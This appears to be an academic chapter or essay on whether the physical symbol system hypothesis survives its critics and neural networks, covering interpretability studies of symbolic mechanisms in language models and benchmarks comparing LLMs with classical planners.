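In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the code for a planner's estimate. The best version solved 368 of the 720 tasks in the 2023 competition's learning track. It beat 19 established heuristics, the strongest of which, HSP's additive heuristic, solved 352.

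## Whether the hypothesis survives its critics and neural networks

The theorems about planning would count against the physical symbol system hypothesis if they showed that symbol systems cannot act intelligently in the time available. The argument is that general intelligence requires acting appropriately and in time, but a symbol system decides what to do by searching, which takes exponential time on some problems. It would therefore sometimes act too late, so manipulating symbols would not be sufficient for intelligence.

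Newell and Simon accepted the premise about search but rejected the conclusion. They never promised a complete planner, and their definition of intelligence allows for limits on speed, so a system can fail on some hard problems and still be intelligent.

The theorems also do not favor a rival theory, because they apply equally to neural networks and to robots without planners. Intractability is an objection to perfect planning by any method, symbolic or not.

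Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, makes a different argument about time that is harder to answer. A symbol system can imitate any other computation, but the imitation may be slow. Suppose a mind has a tenth of a second to recognise a face, and a network does it in that time with a million multiplications. If a symbol system needs a thousand steps to imitate each multiplication, and each step takes as long as one multiplication, it takes 100 seconds. Rosenbloom therefore holds that symbols are sufficient in principle, but not for a mind whose statistical and symbolic processes have to run on the same time scale. The theorems about planning don't cover this slowdown, because it is a constant factor that does not grow with the problem.

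### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus attacked the claim that intelligence requires symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he argued that expertise depends mainly on unconscious skill. Experts see what to do without working through alternatives, and Dreyfus thought no set of formal rules would ever capture this ability.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that a process can be unconscious and still use symbols. A symbol in their sense need not be a word, and recognising a pattern can trigger an action without any plan. Newell and Simon had explained chess masters' intuition this way.

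Vera and Simon also described how people solve the Towers of Hanoi. Beginners often look for the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg. If another disk blocks it, they try to move the largest blocking disk first. This method needs no stored plan, because the solver can see all the necessary information on the pegs. With practice, people tend to switch to planning moves of whole stacks and remembering their goals. Dreyfus expected the opposite, that experts would plan less. But the puzzle has few parts and fixed rules, so it is weak evidence about driving or conversation.

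Dreyfus was right about a practical difficulty. Programmers made little progress in writing rules for recognising faces or holding conversations, and the programs that now do these things well learned from examples. But these programs run on ordinary computers, so their success does not support the stronger claim that brains do something no computer can. Nilsson (2007), in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, replied to that claim that the brain is computational.

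### Symbols and their meaning

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to produce fluent answers to questions in Chinese, without understanding the questions or the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this thought experiment to current systems.

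Stevan Harnad restated the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more unknown words. Some symbols must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, for example from seeing the things they name. Harnad proposed grounding them in sensory images and learned categories.

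Searle's Chinese room argument does not refute the hypothesis, which is about intelligent action. The room produces the right answers whether or not anything in it understands them. Harnad's point about grounding matters more for action, since a robot whose symbols are connected to nothing cannot pick up a block. Nilsson replied that the hypothesis already includes grounding, and Newell and Simon's definition of designation does require access to the object.

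Vera and Simon's reply leaves Harnad's question open. They write that perceptual and motor processes give a system's symbols their meaning, but the hypothesis does not explain how those processes turn a camera image into the fact that C is on A.

### Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis

Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots, proposed the physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). It holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensing and acting. Brooks thought such a system would have little need for traditional symbols. In his view, the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that looks often enough does not need a stored description.

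This works only for what the robot can sense at the moment. Vera and Simon give the example of a chimpanzee that people carry to hidden food by a roundabout route through familiar ground. It later returns by the most direct path, so it must have stored something about the layout. They also report that Chuck Thorpe's group built robots similar to Brooks's, which found their way around buildings but failed badly outdoors. The group had to rethink the design for Navlab, a vehicle that combined planning with quick reactions.

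Some critics explain intelligence by simple reactions. Nilsson replied that mindless parts produce only mindless behaviour. His reply assumes the point in dispute, because Brooks expected intelligence to emerge as he added layers to his robots. However, none of those robots came close to general intelligence, so they are not counterexamples to the claim that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system.

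### Neural networks as a competitor

Connectionists try to explain intelligence with networks of simple units that pass numbers along weighted links. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) proposes that these numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A network might represent a cup of coffee by activity in units for curved edges, heat and brown liquid, with no single unit for "cup".

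Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected to neural networks as models of thought in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this property by construction because it can put the same symbols in a different order, but a neural network might learn one sentence and not the other.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) review this debate and find that large networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences the language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. But a misspelling or a change in capitalization can still alter a model's behaviour, and models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs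 perhaps 10 to 100 million.

These results weaken the case that intelligence requires symbols, which rested partly on the lack of a competing explanation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest a compromise in which logic and grammar may describe the problems minds solve, while the processes that solve them only approximate logic and grammar. That would keep a role for symbols but give up the hypothesis, which is a claim about the processes.

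Nilsson was willing to add numerical processing to symbol systems. As Rosenbloom notes, this concedes part of the original claim. Newell and Simon had argued for sufficiency by pointing to what purely symbolic programs had achieved, and those achievements are less convincing evidence now that numerical methods do better on many of the same tasks.

### What counts as a symbol

Whether neural networks are counterexamples depends on what a symbol is. Vera and Simon defined a symbol broadly as a pattern that designates something and that the system can tell apart from other patterns. They classed Brooks's robots as orthodox symbol systems because the robots convert sonar readings into a map and the map into a command to turn. They regarded Pengi's marker for "the bee that is chasing me" as a symbol too, much like the word "she". They also counted DNA and, in principle, the activation of a neuron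 as symbols.

Vera and Simon even believed that ALVINN, a neural network in one version of Navlab that had learned to steer from camera images, was symbolic. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) disagreed in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, where they complained that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis.

If every signal is a symbol, the claim of sufficiency becomes nearly trivial. Every computer program manipulates patterns of bits, so every program is a symbol system, and the claim amounts to saying that some program could be intelligent. Touretzky and Pomerleau thought that only a dualist or some other mystic would deny this. The claim of necessity also becomes nearly trivial, since every brain passes signals. Nilsson, who distinguished symbols from signals, wrote that a symbol-manipulating computer can simulate any physical process, but that describing the simulation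 in terms of symbols rather than signals may be hopelessly cumbersome.

Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, objected that processes in the brain differ in kind from the symbols people create, such as words and maps. Newell had allowed for this objection in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), where he treated the claim that the symbols in his definition include the ones people use every day as a further hypothesis.

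The 1976 definition is stricter than Vera and Simon's, which leaves out most of the five additional requirements. Brooks's robots fail the requirement of free creation because they cannot build arbitrary new expressions, and the requirement of stability because they discard information once they have acted on it. With these requirements, the hypothesis is falsifiable.

Rosenbloom loosens the definition again. His symbol is anything indivisible and distinct from other symbols, and it may also carry a number. Each unit in a neural network is then a symbol with its activation as the number, and each link designates the process of multiplying by a weight. He proposes that such hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The success of neural networks then supports the new hypothesis, but the definition is so broad that hardly any program could count against it.

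### Evidence from inside language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Tokens are discrete symbols, but the network represents them as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models "purely connectionist" and contrasts them with Soar, a program design that Newell helped develop and that stores symbols explicitly. Other researchers have looked for symbols inside the vectors.

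Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns such as "cup ink cup, sun pen sun, dog hat ...". The answer is "dog", because each group has the form ABA. They chose tokens at random, so familiar word combinations were no help, and the model was right 95% of the time after two examples. They traced the answer through attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text:

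1. Heads in the early layers label tokens by their role, A or B, regardless of what the token is.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier groups to predict that the next role is A.
3. Heads in the later layers look up the token that has role A in the current group, which is "dog".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one and "ink cup cup, pen sun sun, hat dog ...", which has the form ABB and the same answer, "dog". They copied the activity of selected heads from the second prompt into the first. The model's prediction shifted towards "hat", which would have been the right answer to the first prompt if its form had been ABB. The heads had therefore carried the abstract pattern rather than the word.

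*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports three heads with the same role-labelling behaviour in another trained model, where nobody had built it in. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a network of the type used in language models learned to look up the values of variables by using its internal vectors as a memory with addresses, again without anyone building in the mechanism.

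McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a formula made of symbols could replace a network's vectors. Simply adding up vectors for words would lose their order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. Their formula first combines each word f with its role r, then adds the results and applies one fixed transformation, given by W and b:

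W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb and the final transformation, the two sentences become different tables of numbers:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
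| Dogs chase cats | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |

The first column holds the subject and the second the object, so a network can recover either.

McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in seven language models. When they replaced the models' vectors with ones from the formula, the models' behaviour changed little. They also edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

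These experiments are better evidence than a model's answers alone, because the researchers changed the model's internal structure and saw the expected effect. But the tasks involved patterns, programs, arithmetic, logic and language, where symbols are most likely to be useful. Newell and Simon's studies of people solving logic problems had the same weakness.

### Testing language models against the definition

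The table applies Newell and Simon's definition to a language model on its own and to one that can also store files and run programs.

| Condition | Model on its own | Model with files and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Roles give access to tokens; access to the world is indirect | A file name lets the model change the file |
| Interpretation | Follows written instructions, with some errors | Can run the programs it writes |
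| Arbitrary designation | Accepts new names, but may perform worse with them | The same |
| Expressions for every process | No text designates most of its internal computations | True of its programs, but not of the network |
| Free creation and modification | Can write any text, but must write a new version to change it | Can edit files |
| Stability | Text stays the same while it is within the model's input limit | Files last until something changes them |
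| Essentially unbounded memory | No, because the input limit is fixed | Yes, as in an ordinary computer |

Designation is the most disputed condition. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models work on text without access to the world and that people assign the meaning. Newell and Simon's test requires only the right kind of access to the object a symbol designates. A model that uses the symbol C to send a robot arm to a block passes this test. For a model that only answers questions, the link runs from the block to a person who saw it, to that person's text, and to the model through training. Newell allowed for access through records, but it is unclear whether he would have accepted a chain this long.

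A language model that can use files and programs comes close to meeting the full definition of a physical symbol system, but the computer it uses already meets most of it. On its own, a model lacks unbounded memory and expressions for most of its own processes. People also lack both, since they cannot name most of what their neurons do and their memory is limited. Newell and Simon counted people as symbol systems, so they cannot exclude language models on these two grounds alone.

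Researchers still disagree about whether the symbol-like structures produce all of the model's intelligence or only part of it. Language models seemed to refute the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, but they will support it if researchers find such structures behind most of what the models do, and will be a counterexample if much of their ability can't be described in terms of such structures.

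### How well language models plan

Planning tests are another way to examine these abilities, because a program can check every step of a plan. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes blocks-world tasks with at most five blocks and shortest plans of up to 16 steps. The language models of the time could not reliably solve even these. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, some models solved none. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, who had helped find the mistake in Chapman's criterion, and his colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help planners.

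That conclusion no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave models 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition's learning track. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core, with 8 GiB of memory. The table shows the number of tasks solved. The last column gives the results when random strings replaced all the names in the tasks.

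| Domain | Largest tasks | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 477 blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 284 children | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 899 tiles | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Planetary rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
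| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 78 boxes | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners | 474 spanners | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | | **204** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

DecStar, which won the 2023 Agile Track, solved 227 tasks. Language models improved rapidly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 matched LAMA.

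The models did best where one procedure works for every task in a domain. In the spanner tasks, the agent can only walk forwards and each spanner works only once, so it should pick up spanners as it passes them. LAMA did badly because its estimate ignores deletions and so misses both restrictions. In the blocks world, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers, a simple method that needs no search. The planners still did clearly better than the models on rovers and Sokoban.

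Random names make no difference to a classical planner, but with them GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 instead of 157. For these models, a symbol's usefulness depends partly on what it meant in the training data, which fits poorly with the hypothesis's premise that symbols are arbitrary. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. It often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names.

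Gemini solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu and used far more computation. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while the planners often finished within seconds on one core. The test also accepted any valid plan, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. An agent with a deadline would therefore often do better with a classical planner, if somebody has already written its problem in a planner's language.

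### Language models that help a planner

Language models can write the problem down for a planner. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and a classical planner solves the result. If the planner cannot use the translation, the model uses the planner's feedback to help repair it. Training two small models on example translations greatly increased the share of problems that the planner could solve.

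This division of labour keeps the planner's guarantees, but only for the problem as written. If the model omits a truck's need for fuel, the planner may return a plan that is valid for that problem but leaves the truck stranded. *TESS* (2026) adds that most methods combining language models with classical planners still work mainly on small problems and struggle with many objects.

A model can also write the planner's heuristic, as in the experiment where a model's code narrowly beat 19 established heuristics. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tested this for planners that break tasks into smaller ones, as NOAH did. The models' heuristics had their clearest advantage on rover problems, while a standard heuristic did better in the Robot and Towers domains. The comparison favors the models because it uses the best result for each problem across five models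 and three search methods.

A mistake in a heuristic is less serious than a mistake in a translation. The planner still checks each action against the problem description, so a bad estimate may waste time but cannot make an invalid plan look valid.

### What learned guidance can and cannot change

Learned guidance reduces the number of options a search has to consider. Perfect guidance would eliminate search, but small errors matter in long plans. Suppose a model writes a plan without checking it, picks a suitable action 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake. It completes a 20-step plan 82% of the time, a 200-step plan 13% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one lift task. Under the same assumptions, a model would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to have an even chance of doing so. A planner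 that can backtrack can work with much less accurate guidance.

Training a neural network does not change the worst case. A trained network does a fixed amount of work for each token, so if it outputs only a polynomial number of tokens, it is a polynomial-time algorithm. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard planning problem. Unlimited training time would not help, because Jonsson and colleagues' result about universal plans limits the size and speed of the finished program, however long it took to prepare.

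Some plans are also too long for a model to write out. The binary counter with 17 facts needs 131,071 steps, about twice the 65,536 tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro could use for reasoning. A model could instead write a short program that prints the plan, but an agent would still have to carry out every step.
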